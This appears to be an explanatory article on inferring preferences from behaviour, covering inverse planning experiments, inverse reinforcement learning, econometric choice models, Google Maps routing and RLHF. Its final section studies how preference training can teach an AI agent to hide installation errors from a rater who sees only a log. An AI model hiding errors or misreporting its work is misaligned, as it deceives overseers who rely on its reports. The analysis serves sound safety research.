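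When he reaches the Korean truck, he can eat there at once. The far spot is three steps further, and he will be able to see it after two. If he loves Mexican food and expects the Mexican truck, walking on is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and stopping is worth 5, so he walks on with probability e⁷ / (e⁷ + e⁵) = 0.881. If he loves Mexican food but expects the Lebanese truck, his best option after walking on is to look and come back, which is worth 5 − 4 = 1, so he walks on with probability 0.018.

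At the corner he sees the Lebanese truck one step ahead. The Korean truck is two steps behind him. A lover of Mexican food gets 5 − 2 = 3 by turning back and 0 − 1 = −1 by going on, so he turns back with probability 0.982. For a lover of Lebanese food the values are 3 and 9, so he turns back with probability 0.002.

| Favourite | Expects behind the building | Chance of walking on | Chance of turning back | Probability after he walks on | Probability after he turns back |
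|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | Mexican | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.480 | 0.939 |
| Mexican | Lebanese | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| Lebanese | Lebanese | 0.881 | 0.002 | 0.480 | 0.002 |
| Lebanese | Mexican | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.010 | under 0.001 |
| Korean | Mexican | 0.018 | over 0.999 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Korean | Lebanese | 0.018 | over 0.999 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

He walks past the Korean truck, so he probably wants something else and expects to find it. Wanting Mexican food would explain this as well as wanting Lebanese food, until he turns away from the Lebanese truck. The observer then puts the chance that Mexican is his favourite at 0.96, and is about as confident that he had wrongly expected the Mexican truck to be there. An observer who assumed his goal was the truck he ended up at would have got his favourite wrong.

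The second action is so informative because the student has just looked at the far spot, so the observer knows what he believes about it. Ramsey likewise needed a coin with a known credence before he could measure desires. The calculation also depends on the observer's assumptions about how much effort a step takes and which desires are possible.

### The food-truck experiments

In the 2011 study, Baker and colleagues showed short animations of scenes like this to 17 people from MIT's pool of volunteers, and excluded one who misunderstood the instructions. The 78 animations differed in the buildings, the student's starting point and path, and whether there was a second truck. Shading marked the area the student could not see. After each animation, participants rated how much the student liked each truck, and how strongly he had believed at the start that the far spot held the Lebanese truck,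 the Mexican truck or nothing.

Many participants found the animations that stopped halfway confusing, so the researchers analysed only the 54 that ran to the end. The correlation between the model's predictions and people's average ratings was 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. The correlations were lower for two rival models: 0.67 for desires and 0.11 for beliefs when the student knows where every truck is, and 0.61 and 0.39 when he has beliefs but never updates them.

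*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants, so it is probably a new analysis of the same ratings. It excludes five animations in which the student's path made no sense under any combination of beliefs and desires, and includes the ones that stopped halfway.

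A second experiment reversed the task by asking 176 people online to work out where food carts were from a walker's path. Participants knew that the walker preferred the Afghani cart to the Burmese one and the Burmese to the Colombian, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. In one scene, he looks at the north spot, walks to the west spot, and returns to the north to eat. The north cart can't be an open Afghani one, or he would have stayed. He also came back without checking the east, so he must have found the Afghani cart closed in the west and settled for the Burmese cart in the north. Most participants worked this out, and the model gave the same answer.

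The table gives the 2017 correlations with people's judgements.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion-cue model uses features such as whether the walker is moving towards a truck, without representing mental states. It did almost as well as the full model on beliefs, but it needed ten weights fitted to the first experiment and another 48 fitted to the second.

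The figure of 0.91 for desires slightly overstates how well the model did. The animations fell into seven broad types, such as "checks the far spot and comes back", and people's desire ratings hardly varied within a type. Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual animations had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.07). The model therefore predicted ratings for seven types of scene, which is a weaker result than predicting them for 73 separate animations.

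Beliefs were harder to predict than desires in both papers. Baker and colleagues suggest that actions often show directly what someone wants. For example, a thirsty woman reaches for a glass, but no movement shows as directly what she believes is in it.

### What agreement with people proves

The student in these animations was a small shape that the experimenters moved along a path. He had no real favourite truck, so participants could not be right or wrong about which one he preferred. The high correlations are good evidence about how people attribute beliefs and desires, but not that those attributions are true.

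Baker and colleagues describe what people's inferences achieve but leave open how the brain makes them. People might estimate desires first and then use them to estimate beliefs, instead of weighing every combination of beliefs and desires at once.

A model in which observers assume that people act rationally can describe the observers accurately even if the people they watch are not rational. Baker and colleagues suspect that people plan well when they walk towards food, so observers are often right about them, but that observers make the same assumption in situations where people choose badly. They argue that this is why violations of expected-utility theory, such as people's choices between Allais's lotteries, seem so surprising. That seems plausible, although a result can surprise people for many other reasons.

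### The cost somebody accepts

The model that treated walking as effortless did badly because much of the evidence lies in the effort a person makes. If walking took no effort, anybody who might prefer another truck would look behind the building before choosing, so the detour would show very little.

The psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger and his colleagues call the general idea the naive utility calculus. Observers assume that people weigh rewards against costs, so the cost somebody accepts shows how much they want the outcome. Suppose the student walks 20 steps to the Mexican truck although the Korean truck is only 5 steps away. If each step costs 1, then

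R(Mexican) − 20 > R(Korean) − 5

and he values the Mexican truck by at least 15 more. If on another day the Mexican truck is 30 steps away and he chooses the Korean one, the difference is less than 25. Even babies seem to make a rough version of this inference. Shari Liu and colleagues reported in 2017 that ten-month-olds infer the value of a goal from the cost of the actions that somebody takes to reach it.

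A choice that takes little effort is much less informative. Someone who eats at the nearest truck may love the food or may just be tired. Effort also varies between people, since walking 20 steps is harder with a sprained ankle. An observer who misjudges the effort will misjudge the desire too.

### Which goals to consider

An observer who uses inverse planning can only infer a goal that is on their list of candidates. The 2009 study by Baker and colleagues shows how much the choice of list matters. Participants watched dots, introduced as intelligent aliens, move through simple mazes towards places marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, and sometimes it had a gap. When an alien went round a wall with a gap, people thought it less likely to be heading for B, because the gap would have been a short cut to B. The same path round a solid wall did not make B seem less likely, so observers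 were considering the routes the alien had passed up.

The researchers compared three assumptions about goals and a simple rule that the goal is whatever the alien most recently moved towards. Sixteen people rated the alien's goal while it was moving, and another 16 rated its earlier goals after seeing the whole path. In a third experiment, 23 people watched several paths and predicted how the same alien would travel from a new starting point.

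| Assumption | Goals during the path | Earlier goals, judged afterwards | Future paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Most recent direction | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment, because on most paths the two make the same predictions. They differ mainly when the latest step is ambiguous and the earlier ones are not.

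No single assumption about goals was best in all three experiments. A goal that can change explains a sudden turn, but is little help in predicting next week's route. Subgoals help with that, but an observer who adds enough of them can explain any path. Bayes' rule partly limits this, because complicated goals start with lower prior probabilities and so need more evidence. A man who passes the market once on his way home may have wandered, but if he passes it on his way home from the office, the doctor's and a friend's house, he probably shops there. The researchers suspect that people use the evidence to choose both the kind of goal and the particular goal. If so, the model predicts people's judgements well only after somebody has worked out which kind of goal those people are assuming.

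### Plans that go wrong

A Boltzmann-rational agent works out the value of every option, including all its later consequences, and errs only when it acts. The model can therefore account for an occasional bad step but not for a bad plan. People who lock themselves out of the house, by contrast, have planned badly because they did not think far enough ahead.

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues built a model observer that allows for an agent's mistakes. It assumes the agent plans a few steps, carries them out and then plans again. The agent can also slip when acting, or briefly pursue a muddled version of its goal.

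In one puzzle, an agent wants a red gem behind two locked doors and has one key. It should collect two more keys first, but it opens the first door straight away and gets stuck at the second. People identify the red gem as its goal as soon as the first door opens, even though they can see that the agent will never reach it. The new model makes the same inference. An ordinary Boltzmann model instead raises its probability that the goal is another gem, the yellow one, because it assigns a very low probability to an action that makes the agent's goal impossible.

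In another task, an agent tries to spell one of five words by stacking lettered blocks, but produces "cwoer". People recognise this as a misspelling of "cower", while the Boltzmann model assigns "cower" and "power" equal probability until the agent corrects the mistake.

The new model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.88 in the gem puzzle (18 participants) and 0.89 in the spelling task (27 participants). The researchers chose the best settings for each animation separately, to reflect how people adjust to different individuals. That makes the correlations higher than they would be for predictions made in advance, though the rival models had the same advantage. Simpler models did slightly better on gem puzzles where the agent took only a few false steps.

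Allowing for more kinds of mistake also gives the observer more ways to explain the same behaviour. The agent at the second door may have planned badly, or may have wanted to open a door. The model rules out the second explanation because its list of goals doesn't include opening doors. No observer can tell mistakes from unusual goals without some such assumption about which goals are possible.

### Statements about belief

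People usually describe someone's beliefs in sentences like "she thinks the key is in the first box or the second", rather than as probabilities. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) extended inverse planning to such sentences. A player looks for a gem behind locked doors and knows which boxes contain keys, but the observer doesn't know this. If the player needs a blue key and walks straight past box 1, she presumably doesn't believe it contains one.

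The model lists every combination of goal and box contents and weights each by how well it explains the player's moves. A language model translates each statement about belief into logic, and the statement's probability is the total weight of the combinations in which it is true. The model's judgments correlated with those of 100 participants at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for statements about belief.

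The model's correlation with participants' ratings was 0.92 when every statement started at a probability of 50%, and 0.86 when every arrangement was equally likely. Starting every statement at 50% departs from ordinary Bayesian reasoning, because "a red key in box 1 or box 2" is true in more arrangements than "a red key in box 1" and so should start with a higher probability. Participants ignored this difference. They seem to have been rating how strongly the player's actions supported each statement.

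The player in this study always knows the truth, so the study doesn't test the model on false beliefs. A follow-up, *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), added uncertain and false beliefs and again found that the model correlated highly with people's ratings. GPT-4o and Gemini Pro matched people less well, but they are models from 2024, so this result shows little about current language models.

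### Observers that learn from data

For all these models, researchers specify how agents plan. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, instead trained a neural network, ToMnet, on the behaviour of many simulated agents. One part of the network summarises an agent's past episodes, another summarises the current episode so far, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do.

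ToMnet learned to make some of the same inferences without being programmed to. In one experiment, agents collected objects on a grid, and a fifth of them received a large penalty for moving. If an agent had made a long trip to an object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek out that object again from anywhere on the grid. The prediction was less certain if the agent had taken the nearest object.

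The researchers also adapted the Sally-Anne test, in which a child watches Anne move Sally's toy while Sally is away, and has to say where Sally will look for it. In their version, an agent saw its favourite object and then walked to another location, and sometimes the objects swapped places when it got there. If the agent couldn't see the swap, it went back to the object's old location. ToMnet correctly predicted this even though its input showed the whole grid, and even when its training data contained no swaps. However, ToMnet may have learned only that distant changes rarely affect what an agent does next, so the result is weak evidence that the network represents beliefs.

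ToMnet needed labels to predict beliefs explicitly. The researchers trained it on the simulated agents' reports of where they thought each object was, but people rarely report their beliefs so completely.

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) return to a more structured model. Their network uses the movements of simulated pedestrians to estimate what each pedestrian likes and which of 24 places that pedestrian believes are open. It then predicts a destination from these estimates and the current path. Because the estimates are separate, a researcher can change a belief from "open" to "closed" and see how the prediction changes.

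| Observer | What the researchers supply | What comes from data |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning (Baker and colleagues) | A nearly rational planner, rules for updating beliefs, lists of possible beliefs and desires | A few settings, such as β |
| ToMnet (Rabinowitz and colleagues) | Separate summaries of past and current behaviour, training agents similar to those it will meet, labels for explicit beliefs | How agents behave |
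| Structured network (Doering and colleagues) | Separate beliefs, desires and goals, a fixed list of places, labels from the simulator | How to estimate beliefs and desires from paths |

The structured network identified the right destination 36% of the time from the first half of a path and 56% of the time from the complete path. An inverse-planning method that assumed pedestrians take nearly the shortest route was right 35% and 93% of the time, respectively. The simulated pedestrians did take such routes, which gave inverse planning a large advantage that it might not have with real pedestrians.

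The researchers know these pedestrians' beliefs and desires, unlike the food-truck student's, so they can check the network's answers. The network recovered desires fairly well but did poorly on beliefs. It correctly judged whether a pedestrian believed a place was open about 76% of the time, but no pedestrian thought more than five of the 24 places were closed, so always answering "open" would have been correct at least 79% of the time. It scored 33% on a measure of how well it found the places that pedestrians believed were closed, on which always answering "open" scores 0. Removing its belief estimates changed its accuracy on destinations by less than one percentage point.

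The network infers false beliefs mainly from changes in habit. If someone often goes to a café and then stops, the network can infer that they think it has closed. This works in the simulation because the pedestrians' tastes never change, but a real customer may simply no longer like the coffee.

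## How does inverse reinforcement learning recover a reward from behaviour?

Inverse planning picks from a list of possible goals, such as three food trucks, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches among reward functions, which can contain millions of adjustable numbers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a program learns a policy that earns a lot of reward. In IRL, the program starts from a record of someone's actions and looks for the reward function.

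In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem as finding rewards that would make the observed behaviour optimal, given a Markov decision process that is complete except for its reward function. They suggested that a scientist could use this to find out what an animal or a person is maximising, and an engineer could use it to teach a machine a skill by showing it how an expert behaves.

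Engineers want to recover rewards from behaviour because rewards are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A driver wants to keep a reasonable speed, stay well back from the car in front, keep clear of the kerb and avoid changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they doubted they could say exactly how much weight each goal should get.

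### Why not copy the behaviour?

A simpler approach is imitation learning, in which a program learns to predict what the expert does in each state and then does the same. This can work well while conditions stay the same. But if a program has learned to copy the turns a woman makes on her walk to work, those turns are little help when roadworks close her usual street or she changes jobs. A program that has learned how much she minds walking, and how much more she minds walking beside heavy traffic, can plan a new route. Abbeel and Ng make the same point about highway driving, where the traffic is different every time.

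A reward function may therefore transfer better than copied behaviour, but only if it is close enough to the right one. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and two that fit the old walk may lead to different behaviour on the new one.

### Maximum margin

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so Ng and Russell needed a way to rule out empty answers. They proposed choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Abbeel and Ng developed this idea for rewards that are a weighted sum of features:

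R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) lists the features of a state, such as whether the car is in the middle lane, and w gives the weight of each. If μ(π) is the discounted total of each feature that policy π can expect to collect, the value of the policy is w · μ(π). The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Find the weights, up to a fixed overall size, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
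3. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and add it to the list.
4. Repeat until the margin is smaller than some small number ε.

The program can then mix the policies on its list so that their feature totals come within ε of the expert's. Since the weights have a limited size, the mixture also scores within ε of the expert on the expert's true reward function, whatever that is. Abbeel and Ng note that the algorithm may never find the true weights. This is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to know what the driver cares about, though it hardly matters to an engineer who wants a car that drives well.

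Brian Ziebart and colleagues later objected that margin methods treat the expert's behaviour as clearly better than the alternatives, even though real people make mistakes and care about things that the features leave out. Most methods since then use probabilities instead.

### The softmax choice rule

Like inverse planning, IRL usually assumes Boltzmann rationality, whose formula is also called the softmax choice rule. Suppose walking through the park has a value of 2 to the woman, and walking along the main road has a value of 1. With an inverse temperature β of 1, the chance that she takes the park is

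P(park) = e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.731

If β were 5, she would take the park 99.3% of the time. Only the gap between the values matters, so at the original β, values of 102 and 101 would also give 0.731. Doubling both values and halving β leaves the probability unchanged, so researchers often fix β at 1 and adjust the size of the rewards instead.

In a series of choices, the value of an action has to include what it leads to. The standard approach uses "soft" values:

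Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of being in state s. If an agent always chose the best action, its V would equal its highest Q. The soft V is a smoothed version of that maximum, which is log(e² + e¹) = 2.313 in the example. Q and V depend on each other, but a program can start from any guess and apply the first two equations repeatedly. Each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the values converge to a single solution.

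### Searching for the reward

The program can now try out reward functions and ask how probable each one makes the behaviour. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the reward function, the log-likelihood of the observed choices is

log L(θ) = Σ log π_θ(a | s)

where the sum runs over every choice in the record. Suppose a neighbour watches the woman for 100 mornings and sees her take the park on 73 of them. He wants to know how much more rewarding she finds the park than the road.

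| Gap in reward tried | Park walks predicted | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | −69.3 |
| 1 | 73.1 | −58.3 |
| 2 | 88.1 | −66.7 |

Of these three gaps, 1 fits best. At a gap of 0, the model predicts too few park walks, so he should raise the gap. At 2, it predicts too many, so he should lower it. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the slope of the log-likelihood is proportional to the observed feature totals minus the predicted ones, so the search stops when the two match.

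Here each walk is a single choice, and its value is the same as its reward. In a longer problem, a step may be worth taking only because of where it leads, as when she walks down a noisy street to reach a cash machine. For every reward function the program tries, it has to work backwards from later rewards to find the policy, then forwards to find how often that policy would visit each state. It can then compare the feature totals and adjust θ. This repeated planning takes most of the computing time.

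### Bayesian and maximum-entropy versions

If the neighbour watches for only one morning and sees her walk through the park, maximum likelihood gives no best estimate of the gap. A gap of 1 makes that walk more likely than a gap of 0 does, a gap of 10 makes it even more likely, and the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows.

Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, avoids this by starting with a prior probability for each reward function. Suppose the neighbour initially considers gaps of −2, 0 and 2 equally likely. Under these gaps, the probability that she takes the park walk is 0.119, 0.5 and 0.881 respectively. After seeing her take it, he assigns the gaps probabilities of 0.08, 0.33 and 0.59. He now leans towards thinking she prefers the park, but is far from sure. The calculation is the same as in inverse planning, with reward functions in place of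 goals. Real problems have too many reward functions to list, so programs usually sample likely ones.

Ziebart and colleagues reached the softmax rule from another direction. Their maximum-entropy method considers every policy that would produce the observed feature totals, and picks the most random one, since any other would add a pattern that the totals do not require. Entropy measures this randomness:

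H(q) = −Σ q(a) log q(a)

For a single choice, the same idea amounts to choosing probabilities q(a) that maximise the average value plus an entropy bonus, Σ q(a) Q(a) + (1/β) H(q). Setting the slope to zero, with a constant η to keep the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

Q(a) − (1/β)(log q(a) + 1) − η = 0

and so q(a) is proportional to exp(β Q(a)), which is the softmax rule. In the park example, always taking the park would score 2 with no bonus. Taking it with probability 0.731 has an average value of 1.731 and earns a bonus of 0.582, which together make the soft value of 2.313. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this method and maximum likelihood find the same weights.

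Unlike the maximum-entropy method, the original Bayesian method assumes that the agent will act perfectly after the present choice, so it uses the ordinary maximum for V. Suppose the woman can turn left at her gate onto a single route, or right towards a fork with two routes, and all three routes are equally good. Under the Bayesian model, she turns left half the time and takes each of the other routes a quarter of the time. Under the maximum-entropy model, the fork has a higher soft value because it offers two good options, and she takes each route a third of the time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) treats the Bayesian model's preference for routes with fewer branches as a bias. The model may still describe a person who decides one turn at a time.

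### What the economists had already worked out

Rawat and Rust's survey, published in August 2026, shows that econometricians had derived the same formulas under the name "dynamic discrete choice". Daniel McFadden worked out the softmax rule for single choices in 1973, and John Rust, the survey's co-author, extended it to sequences in 1987. Rust studied a maintenance manager at a bus company who decided each month whether to replace an engine or keep it running. To estimate the manager's costs, Rust's program solved the planning problem for each set of costs it tried and kept the set that made the manager's decisions most likely.

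The economists explain the randomness differently. On their account, the manager always makes the best choice but knows things the observer does not, such as that an engine has started to rattle. They add a term ε(a) for these hidden influences and assume the agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). If the hidden terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right), the agent's choices follow softmax probabilities from the observer's point of view. In the park example, the woman takes the road only when the hidden influences favour it by more than 1, which happens 26.9% of the time.

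Machine learning researchers account for the randomness through the entropy bonus in the agent's objective. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model and the economists' model produce the same values and policy, so no one can tell the models apart using only a record of states and actions. Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' model because they see no clear reason why people would care about the entropy of their own choices.

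The 100 mornings fit both explanations equally well, but which one is true matters when someone acts on the result. Suppose an app offers to send the woman through the park every morning. If she took the road only when she had a letter to post or a friend to meet, her choices were worth 2.313 to her on average, and following the app would cut that to 2. If she took the road by mistake, her choices were worth 1.731 on average, and following the app would raise that to 2.

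Economists mostly estimate rewards to predict what people would do under a new policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so there was little past variation in the tax from which to predict the effect of a cut. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study, which Rust co-wrote, that used Danish drivers' behaviour under the existing tax to estimate what they want. The study then calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

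All of this assumes that the agent's beliefs about the consequences of its actions are correct. An economist can instead fix the desires and estimate the beliefs. In a 2025 study of professional tennis, Rust and co-authors assumed that servers want only to win the game. They used where servers aimed to infer how likely the servers thought each kind of serve was to succeed, and attributed poor choices to distorted beliefs. Tennis suits this method because it is fairly safe to assume that a professional wants to win.

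Economists also found a way to avoid most of the repeated planning. The softmax rule implies that

log(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = β (Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′))

so an observer can read gaps in value straight from how often people choose each action. With 73 walks through the park and 27 by the road, the gap is log(73/27), or just under 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) builds on this. An ordinary classifier learns how likely each action is, standard regression methods estimate the long-run values, and the rewards follow from those. The researcher first has to fix a reference point in every state, for example by declaring that doing nothing has a reward of zero.

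### Google Maps

The largest published application of IRL is to routes in Google Maps. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) treats each road segment as a state and each turn as an action, which gives about 200 million states. The team trained reward functions with up to 360 million parameters on 110 million trips.

Learning rewards had a practical advantage over learning a policy. The best turn at a junction depends on the driver's destination, so a policy needs separate entries for each one, while a reward function can stay the same for all. Google can calculate the reward for each road segment once, store it, and use a fast search to find the best route whenever somebody asks.

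*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) reports a headline gain of 16 to 24% in route quality, measured as the share of trips in which the driver's route exactly matched the suggested one. For driving worldwide, this share rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16% but only about 7 percentage points. The 24% gain was for scooters and other two-wheelers, for which the team had data from only nine test areas. On a measure that gives credit for partly matching routes, the score for driving rose from 0.691 to 0.721.

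An exact match shows only that a driver took the route, which may not have been a good one. The trips came from people who had navigation switched on, and some of them were presumably just following Google's directions. The team also removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, so pleasure trips may be missing.

The results for driving in the nine test areas show where the improvement came from.

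| How the route was chosen | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Shortest predicted time | 40.3% |
| Shortest time, with hand-set penalties for things like U-turns | 42.7% |
| IRL with a weighted sum of road features | 45.5% |
| IRL with a neural network | 46.3% |
| IRL with a separate number for every road segment | 49.3% |
| IRL with the neural network and the separate numbers | 50.3% |

The separate numbers for each road segment made the biggest difference, and some of them have little to do with what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, so Google sent people on a long detour. The gate was almost never closed, so drivers used the road anyway, and the program gave that segment a large positive reward. The reward made up for an error in the map, since drivers correctly believed they could use the road. Someone reading the reward function as a list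 of desires would wrongly conclude that drivers especially liked that segment. The large reward still improved the directions, but it would mislead people if the owner started locking the gate.

The choice of behavioural model mattered much less. With the largest reward function, the Bayesian model matched 49.9% of trips, the maximum-entropy model 50.1%, and the team's own method 50.3%. The team's method uses soft values for the next few steps and assumes the single best route after that. It worked best with a horizon of 10 steps. The team suggests that people may also plan the next few turns carefully and the rest roughly, but a difference of 0.2 percentage points is weak evidence for this.

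### Other uses in 2025 and 2026

Self-driving cars are a natural application of IRL, because there is plenty of data on human driving and nobody can write down all the trade-offs. Rawat and Rust quote a 2025 paper reporting that IRL has been very successful at predicting how vehicles will move and at guiding cars in unfamiliar surroundings. Travel researchers have used it to model how people plan their daily activities. In one 2025 study, they fitted a simple softmax model to the output of a neural network to recover preferences that a person could read.

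A 2026 study by Peter Lee and colleagues estimated what readers want from serial fiction, using the text of each chapter as part of the state. After each chapter, a reader decides whether to continue, partly for the next chapter and partly for what might come later. The researchers separated these two motives by assuming that stopping has a reward of zero. They concluded that publishers would earn more by charging for the most gripping chapters and leaving the weaker ones free. According to Rawat and Rust, the model also accurately predicted how readers would respond in a field experiment, although it was trained only on the control group. This is much better evidence for the model than a close fit to its training data.

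Lee and colleagues used adversarial IRL, which is designed for problems with too many states to list. One neural network learns to tell the expert's behaviour from a learner's, while the learner trains to make the two indistinguishable. The first network has a separate term for the reward, intended to distinguish what the agent wants from how its surroundings work. In a 2018 experiment, researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy from an older adversarial method without the separate term failed completely, but with the separate reward the robot could learn a new way to crawl. The proof that this method recovers the true reward holds only if each action's outcome is certain and the reward depends on the state alone, so Lee and colleagues needed their extra assumption about stopping.

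IRL has also been applied to language models, where the people who supply the training data vary in skill. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, point out that maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, even if it isn't what works best. Their method takes an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible performance. It keeps only the reward functions under which everyone is within their limit, so each extra person can rule out more of them. It outperformed the methods they compared it with in a simple grid world and in fine-tuning a language model. However, somebody has to supply the limits, and a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward.

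### When the person knows the machine is learning

In the methods so far, the person acts as though nobody were watching. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed this in 2016 with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game between a person and a machine. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_person, a_machine; θ), but only the person knows θ, which describes what she wants. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as she acts.

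Sharing a person's reward function is different from copying it. If a robot sees a woman enjoy her coffee, it should learn to make coffee for her, not to seek coffee for itself. Because the robot is uncertain about her reward function, it has a reason to ask a question, or to wait and watch, whenever what it learns might change its plan enough to be worth the delay.

The person, in turn, has a reason to teach. Suppose a woman and a kitchen robot are making drinks for a party. A cup of tea is worth θ to her and a cup of coffee 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She first makes two teas, two coffees or one of each. The robot then makes ten teas, ten coffees or six of each. Her θ is 0.55, so she slightly prefers tea.

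If she ignores the robot, she makes two teas, which are worth 1.1 to her, rather than one of each, which is worth 1. The robot learns that θ is above 0.5, so its average estimate is 0.75. It makes ten teas, expecting them to be worth 7.5, but they are worth only 5.5 to her, and the total is 6.6. If she makes one of each instead, a robot that knows she is teaching can infer that she has no strong preference. It makes six of each, and the total is 7. The pair does best if she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.42 and 0.58, even though one of each is almost never her best choice on its own.

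An ordinary IRL program would treat her mixed pair as a small mistake. The cooperative robot learns more from it, but only because it correctly models why she made it. If she made one of each because she had run out of tea bags, the robot would draw the wrong conclusion and make the wrong drinks. Remaining uncertain about θ does not prevent this, because the robot updates its beliefs about θ using the same mistaken model of her behaviour.

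## How are preferences inferred from comparisons and other feedback?

Inverse reinforcement learning needs somebody who can do the task. Many people who could not write a good summary of a contract can still tell which of two summaries is better, though they would struggle to score either one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this ability. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the one she prefers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these picks by giving each answer a score. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Developers have used some version of RLHF to train ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude.

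### Turning picks into scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

R(A) is the score of answer A. This is the softmax rule for two options, so the difference between the two answers' scores is again the logarithm of the ratio of how often each is picked.

Suppose raters compare three answers to a question about back pain, with 100 comparisons for each pair. They prefer A to B 80 times, which implies a gap of log(80/20) = 1.39 between their scores. They prefer B to C 60 times, which implies a gap of 0.41. The gap between A and C should then be 1.79, so A should beat C about 86 times. But A wins only 75 times, so no three scores fit all the results exactly. The reward model is instead fitted with the scores that make the raters' choices most likely, which are 1.35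 for A, 0.22 for B and 0 for C.

| Pair | Picks for the first answer | Picks the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 80 | 76 |
| B or C | 60 | 56 |
| A or C | 75 | 79 |

Only the differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. A real reward model is a neural network that takes the prompt and the answer as input, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

If people choose by this formula, unlimited comparisons reveal the total reward of every possible course of events, up to an added constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that this result also requires the rater to see everything that happened.

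### What the rater thinks she is judging

A rater's pick depends on both what she wants and what she believes about the two answers, so, as in the umbrella example, the pick alone can't separate the two. The Bradley-Terry formula avoids this problem by using each answer's actual value, as though the rater could not be mistaken about it. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some approved of clips in which the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. A program that assumes they were not mistaken will conclude that they wanted the hand in front of the ball.

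Lang and colleagues put the belief back. In their model, the rater sees only a log, and she values it at the average over what she thinks may have happened:

V(log) = Σ P(events | log) × G(events)

G is again the total reward, and V replaces R in the Bradley-Terry formula. In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. The table shows a version where the rater strongly dislikes hidden errors but thinks there is only a 10% chance that an error was hidden when the log doesn't mention CUDA.

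| After installing the driver, the agent | What the log shows about CUDA | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Fails and shows the error | Error | −4 | −4 |
| Fails and hides the error | Nothing | −9 | 0 |
| Stops without trying | Nothing | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the installation works half the time. An agent that shows its errors is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly. An agent that hides them is worth 1, but she values it at 5.5. Training on her picks therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors. In this version, she would prefer the agent that shows its errors only if she put the chance of a hidden error above 50%.

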